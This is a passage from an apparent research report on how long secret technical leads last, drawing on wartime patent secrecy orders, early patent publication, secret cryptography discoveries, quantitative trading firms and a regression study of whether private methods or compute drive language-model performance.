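Changes in the law provide more direct evidence about secrecy, because they alter how long an invention stays hidden without changing the invention. In July 1940 the US Congress gave the patent office the power to forbid inventors from disclosing inventions that might help an enemy. The office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the Second World War, on roughly one in 25 patent applications. They covered radar, synthetic rubber and cryptography, among other fields. An inventor who broke an order risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The government cancelled most of the orders at once in November 1945.

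Gross used this sudden ending to estimate how much harm secrecy did. An invention placed under a secrecy order in 1940 could stay hidden for five years, while one from 1945 might stay hidden for only a few months. He compared each year's secret patents with other patents from the same year and technology class, then measured how the gap changed over the war. Simply comparing secret and ordinary patents would mislead, because officials chose important inventions to keep secret. Secret patents eventually received about 2.6 more citations than similar patents, when the average was 4.6.

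Among firms without wartime government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. The difference appeared mainly in citations by inventions from three to four years later and then faded. Long secrecy seems to have deprived the country of a generation of follow-on inventions, but inventors returned to the ideas once they were public. Gross found no such effect for firms with contracts. Those firms could ask for permission to share secret inventions with suppliers and other approved parties, which may explain why secrecy did less harm to work that built on theirs.

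The orders also kept inventions off the market. Gross searched Du Pont's product catalogues for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. Hardly any terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, compared with about 10% of terms from ordinary patents. By the 1949 edition there was no significant difference.

He tested whether the secrets leaked by tracking words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common in other patents or in books than words from ordinary ones. Use of the words from secret patents then jumped and stayed higher. Secrecy evidently kept these ideas out of print, though word counts cannot show whether engineers discussed them privately or foreign spies obtained them.

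A wartime government could threaten inventors with prison, and a company has weaker means of keeping its staff quiet, so the orders probably show secrecy at its most effective. The study's records are also incomplete, since citations are available only from February 1947 and about a quarter of the secret applications that Gross identified had not become patents by 1979. Two of those, both on cryptography, stayed secret until 2000.

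### Earlier publication of patent applications

The American Inventor's Protection Act of 1999 moved the law in the opposite direction by requiring the US patent office to publish most applications after 18 months, starting in November 2000. Before that, the office kept an application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. *Forced Out of the Closet*, a study of American patents from 1976 to 1996, found that major inventions took longer to get through the process, so under the old rule they tended to stay secret longest.

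*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) compares 316,563 American patents with their "twins", patents for the same inventions at the European Patent Office. The European office had always published applications after 18 months, so its patents show what would have happened without the new law.

The American patents received 14.7% more citations than their twins over the ten years after publication, but only 5.7% more over five years and slightly fewer over three. The average wait for a first citation and for later ones fell by 25 to 29%. This is weaker evidence, because the wait is measured from the application date, so earlier publication shortens it almost automatically. The ten-year count avoids this problem because it starts when the patent becomes public.

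The ten-year result is surprising because the inventions were already public in Europe. American inventors apparently often didn't read the European versions. The effect was larger for patents with twins in Japan, whose patent office publishes in Japanese. A disclosure only helps people who can find and read it, so a method described in an obscure place may go unused for years even though it isn't secret.

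Earlier publication also seems to have reduced duplicated work. After the law, the most similar patents became less alike and more distant ones overlapped more, which suggests that inventors avoided repeating their rivals' work and borrowed more from other areas. Publicly traded firms whose patents had previously taken longest to appear increased their research spending. A firm whose patents came out about 16 months earlier than another's spent about 4% more. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* (Hegde and Luo, 2018) found that inventors in medicine licensed their inventions about ten months sooner, presumably because buyers learned of them earlier.

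These benefits may not carry over to a single organisation that decides to publish. The law applied to almost everyone, so firms that disclosed more could also read more, and a patent still gave each inventor some protection from copying. An AI developer that publishes a training method when others do not gets neither advantage. Inventors could avoid early publication by giving up foreign protection, and they did so for 8.6% of successful applications between 2000 and 2003. Hegde and colleagues found that the law had its largest effects in the industries where inventors did this most often. The inventions that people most wanted to hide may therefore be the ones whose disclosure would help others most.

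### Dating a secret lead after the fact

Historians can occasionally date a secret discovery precisely, when an organisation opens its records or a former insider explains what it knew. They need the date of the internal work, the date when outsiders published their version, and good reason to believe that the two discoveries are the same. The best-known cases come from cryptography.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes this need, because each person publishes one key for encrypting messages and keeps another for decrypting them. James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in January 1970 that this was possible in principle, but he had no practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. It relies on the difficulty of working out which two large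 prime numbers someone has multiplied together. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could listen to.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the general idea and a method of key exchange in November 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the method based on primes in April 1977. Neither group knew of GCHQ's earlier work, which the agency revealed only in December 1997.

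In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard. By 1974 its designers knew about differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and can work out the key from patterns in how the results differ. IBM strengthened the cipher against this attack and, after discussions with the US National Security Agency, kept the reason secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990, and Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, confirmed in 1994 that the company had known about it.

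| Discovery | Secret discovery | Open publication | Lead | Secret work revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | GCHQ, January 1970 | November 1976 | 6 years 10 months | 1997 |
| Encryption with large primes | GCHQ, November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months | 1997 |
| Key exchange | GCHQ, 1974 | November 1976 | 2 to 3 years | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years | 1994 |

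Some of these dates are better documented than others. Ellis and Cocks wrote dated internal papers when they made their discoveries. Williamson did not write up the simplest form of his key exchange until August 1976, three months before Diffie and Hellman's paper appeared, so his lead is much shorter if we accept only written evidence. For IBM we depend mainly on Coppersmith's account, which he published 20 years later. The cipher's design supports him, because Biham and Shamir found that it resisted their attack unusually well and that small changes made it much weaker.

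IBM's case is especially relevant to AI because the cipher was public from 1975. Outsiders could study every detail, and some suspected its designers had hidden a weakness in it, but for 15 years none of them published the real reason for its design. An organisation can release a product, or even its full specification, and still keep the most important knowledge behind it secret.

A long lead can also be worth little. GCHQ hardly used public-key cryptography, partly because it needed a lot of computing power for the time, and the method became important only after outsiders rediscovered it. It never gave the agency a large lead in what it could do, so by this report's definition it was not a decisive advance for GCHQ. We also can't infer much from these cases about how long an AI secret would last. Few people outside governments worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, while thousands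 of researchers in competing companies now work on similar AI problems, which makes independent rediscovery much more likely.

### Why revealed secrets are a biased sample

We only know about secret leads that somebody has revealed, and organisations are most willing to reveal a secret once it has lost its value. GCHQ and IBM's designers both spoke after outsiders had published the same discovery. The owner of a method that nobody outside has found yet has reason to stay silent, so the known cases leave out leads that are still running, including the longest ones. A historian listing wartime secrets in 1999 would have missed the two cryptographic inventions in Gross's data that were still secret more than 50 years after the war.

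The bias can be large. Suppose secrets last ten years on average, and those still hidden have the same chance of coming out each year. Of the discoveries made eight years ago, about 55% would be public by now, with an average lead of only three and a half years. Someone who looked only at the revealed cases would think secrets last about a third as long as they do. The problem is worse for recent discoveries. OpenAI began to withhold most details of its leading models in 2023, so no method it has hidden since then can yet have a known lead of more than four years.

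Other kinds of selection make secret leads look longer or more important than they are. Historians rarely write about three-month leads, and organisations seldom publicise secret projects that failed. People who made a discovery in secret may want credit for it, and may remember an early, vague idea as the finished invention. We can't tell which of these biases is larger. The cryptography cases show that leads of several years, and once of about 16, are possible, but not how common they are.

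### Why citations cannot reveal unpublished work

Knowledge can pass between two organisations without leaving a citation if either keeps its work secret, because a citation needs both a citing document and a cited one.

| | The recipient publishes its work | The recipient keeps its work secret |
|---|---|---|
| **The source published its method** | A citation can appear | No citation |
| **The source kept its method secret** | No document to cite | No citation |

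Suppose a researcher leaves one AI company for another and brings an unpublished training method with her. If her new employer uses the method without disclosing it, citation counts will miss the leak, even if the knowledge is very valuable. If the new employer later publishes the method, readers will credit that company with the discovery. Citation counts also miss a university's influence when a secretive company builds on its paper.

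When a field becomes more secretive, citations between firms fall even if knowledge leaks as fast as before. An economist who relied on citations could wrongly conclude that firms had stopped learning from each other. The citation-based estimates by Arora and colleagues also have this limitation. Because firms tend to hold back their best methods, citations are least informative about the discoveries that matter most for a decisive advance.

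## Quantitative finance as a precedent for private research

Quantitative trading firms use mathematical models to decide what to buy and sell, and they publish almost none of their best research. Outsiders cannot follow their discoveries through citations, but they can get some idea of how good the methods are from the firms' profits, and some details have come out through lawsuits and interviews. The industry therefore offers rare evidence of how far private research can get ahead of published work and how long it can stay ahead.

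### The Medallion fund

The mathematician Jim Simons, a former code breaker, founded Renaissance Technologies in 1982. Before fees, its Medallion fund returned an average of 66% a year from its start in 1988 up to 2018 and never had a losing year, according to *Famed Medallion Fund "Stretches ... Explanation to the Limit," Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020). The professor, Bradford Cornell, calculated that $100 would have grown to almost $400 million at these rates, compared with $1,910 in the stock market.

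No investor could have earned that, because Medallion pays out its profits to stay small. Its total profit is more informative. Bloomberg's *How Renaissance's Medallion Fund Became Finance's Blackest Box* (2016) put it at about $55 billion over 28 years, or roughly $2 billion a year.

The 66% figure comes from Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book about Simons. A review of the book by AIER, an American economic research institute, notes that only regulators and auditors have had access to the firm's accounts. *Simons at Renaissance Cracks Code, Doubling Assets* (Teitelbaum, 2007) provides a partial check. It drew on Medallion's annual reports and gave a return of 38.5% a year after fees from the end of 1989 to 2006. That period starts just after the fund's one losing year, and adding 1988 and 1989 lowers the figure to about 34%, which is still extraordinary. Fees explain much of the gap between these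 returns and the 66% figure, since Medallion has charged as much as 5% of assets and 44% of profits.

The fund's individual predictions are only slightly better than chance. Robert Mercer, who later ran the firm with Peter Brown, reportedly told a friend that Medallion was right on 50.75% of its trades. If a fund makes n independent bets of equal size and wins each with probability p, then

expected gain / typical fluctuation ≈ (2p − 1) × √n

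At 50.75%, 2p − 1 is 0.015. The ratio is 0.15 after 100 bets, so luck mostly decides the result. It is 1.5 after 10,000 bets and 15 after a million, when an overall loss is almost impossible. Real trades are not independent and cost money to make, but the calculation shows how a firm can get rich from very weak signals. Brown once gave an example: the French stock market was slightly less likely to rise when Paris was cloudy. He said other traders would long ago have used up any strong signals that made obvious sense.

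Medallion's lead therefore seems to consist of many small discoveries and a system for combining them. Bloomberg describes dozens of strategies that run together on several million lines of code. Renaissance also has unusually good data, and it studies how its own trades move prices. A rival that learned only one of these things would still be far behind.

### Researchers from IBM

Brown and Mercer joined Renaissance in 1993 from IBM, where they had worked on speech recognition and machine translation. Their group had trained a language model on about 100 million words of text to predict the next word, and had published a paper on it. Brown recalls in Goldman Sachs' *A conversation with Renaissance Technologies CEO Peter Brown* (2023) that the work met with little enthusiasm because most researchers thought a translation program needed rules of grammar. Brown and Mercer also asked IBM to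 let them manage some of its money with the same statistical methods, but IBM refused.

Brown says he left for purely financial reasons, after Simons offered to double his pay (Bloomberg reports a 50% rise). Being able to publish was evidently not enough to keep him. He took the offer seriously partly because Simons's first partner, Leonard Baum, had helped to invent an algorithm that the IBM group used heavily, so published mathematics helped a secretive firm to recruit him.

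At Renaissance, Brown and Mercer found that the programs for trading shares made money in simulation but lost it in the market. The mathematicians who wrote them had learned to program from manuals and checked the code by reading it. Brown and Mercer rewrote the whole system, which took about four years to get working. By 2016, share trading produced most of Medallion's profits. Much of what they brought from IBM was skill in building large systems, which is hard to learn from papers even when an organisation publishes freely.

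### How Renaissance keeps its secrets

Medallion stopped taking new money from outsiders in 1993 and had removed almost all of them by 2005, so the firm no longer has to explain the fund to clients. Staff sign 30-page nondisclosure agreements that bind them even in retirement, according to Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019). The firm also defers a quarter of their pay and invests it in Medallion for four years. Few people leave, and those who do mostly move to universities or philanthropy.

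There is little secrecy inside the firm. Researchers meet every week to discuss ideas, and Simons encouraged new recruits to read the files on past strategies, including failed ones. Everyone's pay comes from the same pot, so nobody gains by hiding a discovery from a colleague. This openness probably speeds up research, but it also means a single departing employee can know a great deal. The finance professor Campbell Harvey told Whyte that ideas normally spread between hedge funds through staff turnover, and that Medallion's ideas have lasted because people stay.

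Brown says the firm worked everything out for itself and tries not to hire from other financial firms. It has made exceptions, such as Robert Frey, who joined in 1992 from a Morgan Stanley group that had pioneered computer-driven trading. Frey may well have brought useful knowledge with him.

### Two disputes over departing staff

Alexander Belopolsky and Pavel Volfbeyn left Renaissance in 2003 and went to Millennium Partners, a rival hedge fund. Bloomberg says they announced they were leaving, while Teitelbaum says Renaissance fired them for refusing to sign noncompete agreements. Renaissance sued, alleging that they had used its algorithms to build a share-trading system for Millennium, which they denied. Millennium paid $20 million in 2007 and dismissed them, according to *Renaissance Technologies Corp. Settles Trade Secrets Dispute* (2009) by Cravath, Renaissance's law firm.

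The payment is an unreliable measure of what the alleged leak was worth, because parties settle for many reasons. It was also small, at around 1% of what Medallion probably earned in 2006. The fund continued to average more than 40% a year after fees, so the departures did not end its lead. Perhaps the two men took only a small part of the system with them, or the lawsuit stopped them from using what they knew.

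The lawsuit revealed some of the firm's research. A heavily redacted court decision of July 2007, which rivals read for clues, described three strategies that Renaissance had explored. One used records of unexecuted orders to buy or sell shares at particular prices.

A later case shows how vulnerable a single strategy can be. Two traders left the firm Jane Street for Millennium in February 2024, and Jane Street accused them of taking a strategy for trading Indian options. Hedgeweek's *Jane Street and Millennium settle dispute over alleged trading strategy theft* reports that the strategy earned $1 billion in 2023. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Ex-Jane Street Traders Deny Stealing Secrets for Millennium*, Jane Street said its profits from the strategy fell by 50% in March and that only a competitor using it could explain the drop. The traders denied using confidential information, and the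 firms settled in December. The 50% figure comes from one side in a lawsuit and covers one month, so it is weak evidence of the size of the loss. But if it is roughly right, a leak cut the value of a very profitable secret within weeks.

Jane Street also shares ideas freely among its staff, and Claims Journal (2024) notes that the firm does not require noncompete agreements. It relies on confidentiality agreements, which are harder to enforce when the secret is an idea someone can remember.

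### Edward Thorp's option formula

The mathematician Edward Thorp used an important formula for valuing options for about six years before anyone published it. An option is the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. Thorp was trading warrants, which are options to buy a company's shares, issued by the company itself.

In 1967 he calculated what a warrant would be worth on average when it expired, on the assumption that the share price grew at the risk-free rate of interest. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published almost the same result in 1973:

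Value = xN(d₁) − ce⁻ʳᵀN(d₂)

x is the share price, c is the strike price, r is the risk-free interest rate and T is the time left in years. N is the cumulative normal distribution, and d₁ and d₂ depend on x, c, r, T and how much the share price fluctuates.

MacKenzie's *An Equation and its Worlds* (2003) identifies one difference between the formulas. Thorp did not discount the value at expiry, because brokers in his market held the money from the warrants he sold. His formula therefore gives the Black-Scholes value multiplied by eʳᵀ. For a one-year option on a $100 share, with a $100 strike price, 5% interest and 20% volatility, the Black-Scholes value is $10.45 and Thorp's is $10.99.

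Thorp had a formula that worked but no proof, and he told MacKenzie he had guessed that the growth rate should equal the interest rate. Black and Scholes justified this by showing that someone who holds an option can cancel the risk from small price movements by selling the right number of shares, so the combination should earn only the risk-free rate. Their explanation gave other economists something to check and extend, though a trader can profit without one. The options market was tiny in 1970. By the end of 2002, there were $165.6 trillion of derivatives (options and similar contracts) outstanding. MacKenzie argues that the published theory helped make markets behave more as it predicted.

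The six-year lead overstates how far ahead Thorp was. Black and Scholes worked out the main idea in 1969 but had trouble getting a journal to accept their paper, so they were only two or three years behind him. Thorp had also published part of his method in *Beat the Market*, his 1967 book with Sheen Kassouf, which explained how to offset the risk of a warrant with shares. Black later wrote to Thorp that he and Scholes had taken this idea a step further, though Scholes said he had not read the book when he began work on the problem. An organisation that publishes some of its research may help others find what it has held back.

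Thorp described two more private discoveries in an interview, *Putting the Cards on the Table* (Towle, Baker and colleagues, 2011). He had programmed a way to value American puts, which are options to sell a share at any time before they expire, and brought the results to a dinner with Black in late 1974 or early 1975. When Black said that nobody had solved the problem, Thorp put his papers back in his briefcase. His researchers also found that shares that had recently fallen tended to outperform those that had risen, which is the basis of a strategy called statistical arbitrage.

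| Private discovery | Thorp's group | Others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option formula | 1967 | Derived 1969–70, published 1973 | 2–3 years to rediscovery, 6 to publication |
| Value of American puts | About 1974 | Published about 1977 | About 3 years |
| Statistical arbitrage | December 1979 or January 1980 | Found at Morgan Stanley in 1982 | 2–3 years |

These dates rest largely on Thorp's memory. They suggest that capable outsiders were usually two or three years behind him, in a field much smaller than AI is now. His secrets also varied widely in value. His lead in pricing American puts earned nothing, because the Chicago options exchange did not list them until about the time academics solved the problem. His firm at first set statistical arbitrage aside because it already had a safer strategy with similar returns. When he later ran a statistical arbitrage fund, its annual returns fell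 from around 20% to the low teens by 2002 as competitors arrived.

### The cost of publishing a trading signal

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured what happens to signals after academics publish them. They collected 97 characteristics, such as a company's size or recent share performance, that 80 studies had linked to later returns. For most of them they built a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the best predicted returns and sold short the fifth with the worst. (Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply.)

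A signal can fade because the pattern in the original study was partly luck. To separate this from the effect of publication, McLean and Pontiff looked at the months between the end of each study's data and the study's publication.

| Period | Average monthly return | Estimated fall from the original study period |
|---|---|---|
| Original study period | 0.582% | – |
| After the data ended, before publication | 0.402% | 26% |
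| After publication | 0.264% | 58% |

The estimated falls differ slightly from what the averages imply because they compare each signal with its own earlier returns. McLean and Pontiff attribute the difference between the two falls, 32 percentage points, to investors who learned from the publications. The loss is proportionally larger for someone already using the signal. On these estimates, publication cut the true monthly return from about 0.43% to 0.25%, a drop of roughly 43%.

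Other evidence supports this explanation. Trading in the affected shares increased after publication, and the signals' returns fell most when the shares were cheap and easy to trade. But the signals still had value, partly because some are costly to exploit.

The estimate probably understates the value of secrecy to a firm like Renaissance. Some traders knew of the signals before publication, which reduces the measured effect of publishing them. Stronger signals also faded more after publication, and a firm's best private signals are likely to be stronger than those academics find in public data.

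### August 2007

Secretive firms can converge on the same methods without realising it. In the second week of August 2007, many of the most consistently profitable quantitative funds suddenly lost money, although the overall stock market moved little on the first two days. The press reported losses of between 5% and 30% for the month so far.

In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) simulated a simple strategy that academics had described in 1990, because they could not see the funds' holdings. Each day the strategy buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, in proportion to the difference. If four shares returned 3%, 1%, 0% and −4%, the average is zero, so for every dollar it puts into the fourth share, the strategy sells short 75 cents of the first and 25 cents of the second.

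Like the funds, this public strategy lost heavily that week and partly recovered on 10 August. Khandani and Lo concluded that at least one large fund had probably sold its holdings in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages. Its sales pushed prices against every fund with similar positions, and some of those funds then sold too. The portfolios that overlapped most with the first seller's, mostly those built by similar methods, lost the most.

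Khandani and Lo call these hypotheses tentative. Their later study, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2011), used transaction data and added a second cause: traders who normally buy when others sell temporarily withdrew. Both accounts imply that the funds held many of the same positions, and few people in the industry had noticed how crowded the strategies had become.

Medallion also lost almost $1 billion, about a fifth of its value, in a few days. Simons wrote to investors in another Renaissance fund that other hedge funds undoubtedly shared some of the firm's signals. Yet Medallion recovered and finished the year up 85.9%. Its methods evidently overlapped with those of its rivals, but the overlap did not account for most of its advantage. AI developers could likewise have many unpublished methods in common and a few that only one developer has. Adding up each developer's secrets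 would then count the shared ones several times and overestimate how much the industry knows that the public does not.

### High-Flyer and DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a publishing developer, came out of High-Flyer, a quantitative fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded in China in 2015. High-Flyer used AI to pick shares and grew with a local team, whereas most of its Chinese rivals had founders from American or European hedge funds, according to *The Madness of High-Flyer* (暗涌Waves, 2023). In 2021 Liang began to buy thousands of Nvidia chips, according to *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup* (Ma, 2025). High-Flyer built supercomputers to analyse financial data, and in 2023 Liang used its resources to start DeepSeek.

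High-Flyer supplied all of DeepSeek's money. DeepSeek had no plans to raise more from investors and had committed to releasing all its models openly, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an introduction to a translated interview with Liang. Trading profits therefore gave DeepSeek some freedom from investors and customers. Those profits were not steady. The fund apologised to its clients for losses around 2021, but it recovered.

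The same person can run a secretive organisation and a publishing one. According to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, Liang argued that OpenAI could not stop others from catching up even if it kept its models closed, and that openness brings a company "soft power". That argument does not apply to a trading signal, which earns less as soon as others use it. Thorp had made a similar distinction when he published his blackjack system out of a sense of academic duty but kept quiet about his option formula out of a sense of duty to his investors.

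DeepSeek was not open about everything. It acknowledged having about 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, but an outside analyst cited by ChinaTalk guessed that it had access to more than 50,000 newer ones. Caixin Global's *How China's Quant Funds Became AI Incubators* (2025) describes heavy investment in language models by Chinese quantitative funds other than High-Flyer, including Ubiquant.

### Differences between trading and AI

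A trading signal becomes less profitable when others use it, because their trades move prices until the opportunity shrinks. When a rival adopts an AI developer's training method, the developer loses its relative advantage and perhaps some customers, but the method still works just as well. Publishing can therefore be worthwhile for an AI developer that gains enough in other ways, as DeepSeek apparently does, whereas a trading firm nearly always loses by publishing. AI developers will probably not become more secretive than trading firms unless they come to value their lead over rivals above everything else.

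Trading strategies also have limited capacity. Renaissance capped Medallion at around $10 billion because larger trades would move prices against it. The fund could not use its lead to take over the market, and it had no reason to seek more clients. An AI developer with a better model can serve millions of customers or run many copies on its own research. A secret lead in AI could therefore have much larger consequences than Medallion's lead did, but a developer that wants to profit from it has more reason to sell access, which exposes the model to testing and distillation.

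A trading firm can confirm from its profits that its research works, without telling anyone. AI developers can also measure their progress privately, with pretraining loss and tests on their own tasks, for example, but these measures are less conclusive than profit. Renaissance's share-trading programs did well in simulation for years while losing real money, and an AI model can likewise score well on internal tests and disappoint in use. Investors and customers can't see the internal results, so a developer still has to demonstrate its models to them.

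AI research also differs from quantitative finance in its cost. Medallion could start small and fund its own growth, while a frontier model needs vast amounts of compute before it earns anything. Most developers therefore need revenue or outside investors, and both make it harder to stay hidden. A very profitable trading firm could be an exception. Medallion's average profit of $2 billion a year would comfortably cover the cost of building a leading system, although Renaissance pays that profit out to the fund's owners. High-Flyer shows that a trading firm can choose to spend its money on AI instead.

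Keeping staff may be the hardest part of Renaissance's approach for an AI developer to copy. Only insiders can invest in its Medallion fund, so employees who leave give up an investment opportunity that no other employer can match. AI companies can offer shares, but so can their competitors, and leading researchers have often moved between companies or started their own.

### Survivorship bias

Renaissance is a famous example because it succeeded. Many other secretive funds failed or produced ordinary returns, and most left little public record. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) concludes that this Renaissance fund "stands alone" and offers few lessons for investors.

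Luck cannot plausibly explain Medallion's results. A fund with an even chance of gaining or losing each year would go 31 years without a loss about once in two billion attempts. The cause is harder to identify. Renaissance is secretive, but it also has exceptional researchers, clean data, cheap borrowing and a willingness to stay small, and we cannot tell from a single winner which of these mattered. In 2018 Medallion gained 76%, while two funds that the same firm opens to outsiders gained 8.5% and 3.2%. Those funds follow different strategies, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows that secrecy alone does not produce returns like Medallion's.

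There is also no public record of a trading firm leading general machine learning. Renaissance is the most likely candidate, since it hired several of the leading researchers in statistical language modelling in the 1990s. It might have kept any later major advances in the field secret, so the lack of evidence is not conclusive. But Brown described Renaissance in 2023 as a firm that knows how to do one thing well, and said that Google and others had taken machine translation to an entirely different level. High-Flyer came closest to the frontier of general AI, through a separate company that published its methods and still trailed the leaders in 2026.

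## How much of an AI developer's lead comes from private methods

Outsiders can judge a secretive trading firm's methods by its profits. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent is to compare how well its models perform with how much compute went into training them. If two developers use the same compute and one gets a much better model, that developer must have better methods or data.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They found that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, which suggests that private methods matter little there. If they are right, a secret method is unlikely to produce a decisive advance unless its owner also has far more compute than its rivals. But the result depends on some doubtful compute figures,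 and it is weaker evidence about leads than it seems.

### The regression

The study uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, adjusted for lucky guesses. Its equation is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

The left side is the log-odds of the score y. It is 0 for a score of 50%, 1.4 for 80% and 2.2 for 90%. Log-odds suit benchmarks because a score cannot pass 100%, so the same improvement in a model adds fewer points near the top. β₀ is a constant, and the other terms are:

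- **Compute (c).** This is training compute, estimated from the number of parameters and training tokens. β is the gain from ten times as much compute, which came out at 0.79.
- **Period (δ).** This depends on which of three periods the model came out in, and measures progress shared by all developers.
- **Developer (ν).** This is the developer effect, or "secret sauce". It measures how much better a developer's models are than those of small developers, given their compute and period.
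- **Model (ε).** This is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

The developer effect includes methods that the developer has published, so it does not measure secrecy. The period effect can include secret methods. If several developers privately discovered the same technique at about the same time, the gain would look like shared progress.

### From a developer effect to a compute factor

To express a developer effect as compute, we ask how much extra compute would raise the log-odds by the same amount:

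compute factor = 10^(ν / β)

Microsoft's effect is 1.41. Dividing by 0.79 gives 1.78, and 10 to the power 1.78 is about 60, so Microsoft's models performed as if they had used 60 times as much compute as a small developer's. The same calculation gives these factors for some of the others:

| Developer | Developer effect | Standard error | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 0.07 | About 60 |
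| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | About 60 |
| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9 |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2.3 |

The estimates are least precise for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which are among the developers whose secrets matter most here. OpenAI's 95% range runs from about one-fifth to more than 500 times a small developer's efficiency. The study therefore shows that developers differ in efficiency, but it doesn't show that private methods give these three any advantage.

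Microsoft and Nvidia probably owe some of their high factors to distillation and synthetic data (text that one model generates to train another). The research group Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capability with 3% of its training compute. Compute figures usually leave out the larger model, so some of what looks like better technique is uncounted compute.

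### What explains the differences between models

Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition to divide the variation in scores among the factors in their regression. This method adds the factors in every possible order and averages how much each improves the fit. Compute explained 32% of the variation across all models and 45% among the 122 from major developers. Developer effects explained 14–34%, depending on the sample, and shared progress explained 3–10%.

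Differences between individual models account for the remaining 32–47%. Even among one developer's models, and after allowing for release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times more compute to match one at the 90th percentile. Part of this spread must come from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), because most of the data came from a leaderboard on which 770 entries derive from only 211 base models.

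Shared progress was worth 7.5 times the compute between the first period and the last. But training compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold, which is why it dominates the comparison of the best early model with the best late one. The smallest models able to reach a modest score give a very different picture:

| Change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model scoring at least 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
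|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer effect | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model effect | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Minitron 4B did slightly better than Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute. Progress shared across developers and advantages specific to the developer contributed about equally to this reduction. Mertens and colleagues conclude that private methods are mainly useful for making small, cheap models, and that no company is likely to dominate the frontier for long without better access to compute.

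### Doubts about the frontier result

The frontier comparison depends heavily on GPT-4.5's training compute. OpenAI has not disclosed it, so the study uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, training took between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶ operations, 7 to 32 times less than the study's figure. At that speed, 100,000 chips would have needed more than three years to reach 4 × 10²⁷ operations.

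If we put the lower numbers into the regression and change nothing else, compute is still the largest factor, but it accounts for 1.7 to 2.2 points of the 2.5-point gain instead of all of it. GPT-4.5 also no longer looks unusually inefficient.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute figures came from this source. DeepSeek-V3 then became the best late model, and compute accounted for 1.5 points of the roughly 1.8-point difference between the two models' scores. But the compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 also looks too high. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The study's figure of about 6 × 10²⁵ operations matches a calculation that uses all the parameters. Using only the active ones gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, about four times the compute of Llama 2 70B, and compute then explains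 only about 0.5 of the 1.8 points. This correction is rough, because fixing every model of this type would also change the rest of the regression. Still, it suggests that better methods and data produced most of this gain.

The study's results for large models are also consistent with methods mattering a lot. Among the 61 largest models from major developers, ten times the compute added only 0.47 to the log-odds, while OpenAI's developer effect was 0.70 higher than Meta's. That difference equals the effect of about 31 times the compute. The exact factor is unreliable because the sample is small and OpenAI's compute is a guess, but developer effects clearly don't disappear as models get larger.

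Even if compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, that figure mostly reflects how the frontier moved over two years, when compute grew enormously. It doesn't explain why one developer is ahead of another at a given moment. If two developers have similar compute, the one with better methods will lead. On the study's estimates, methods three times as efficient would raise a score of 80% to about 85%.

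We can also express such a lead in time. The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, according to a figure cited by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. A rival on that trend would need about nine months to make up a threefold disadvantage with compute alone. A two-year lead would require methods about 17 times as efficient. That is a lot, but less than the 41-fold spread between models of the same developer. (The rival could also copy the methods, which is the subject of the next section.)

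### Secrets the regression cannot see

The sample contains only released models, so it misses any method that a developer has used only in-house. The regression also gives each developer one fixed effect for the whole period. If a developer made a major discovery in 2024, only its later models would improve, and the regression would attribute much of the gain to the model effects. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge this, but had too few models to test whether developer effects changed over time.

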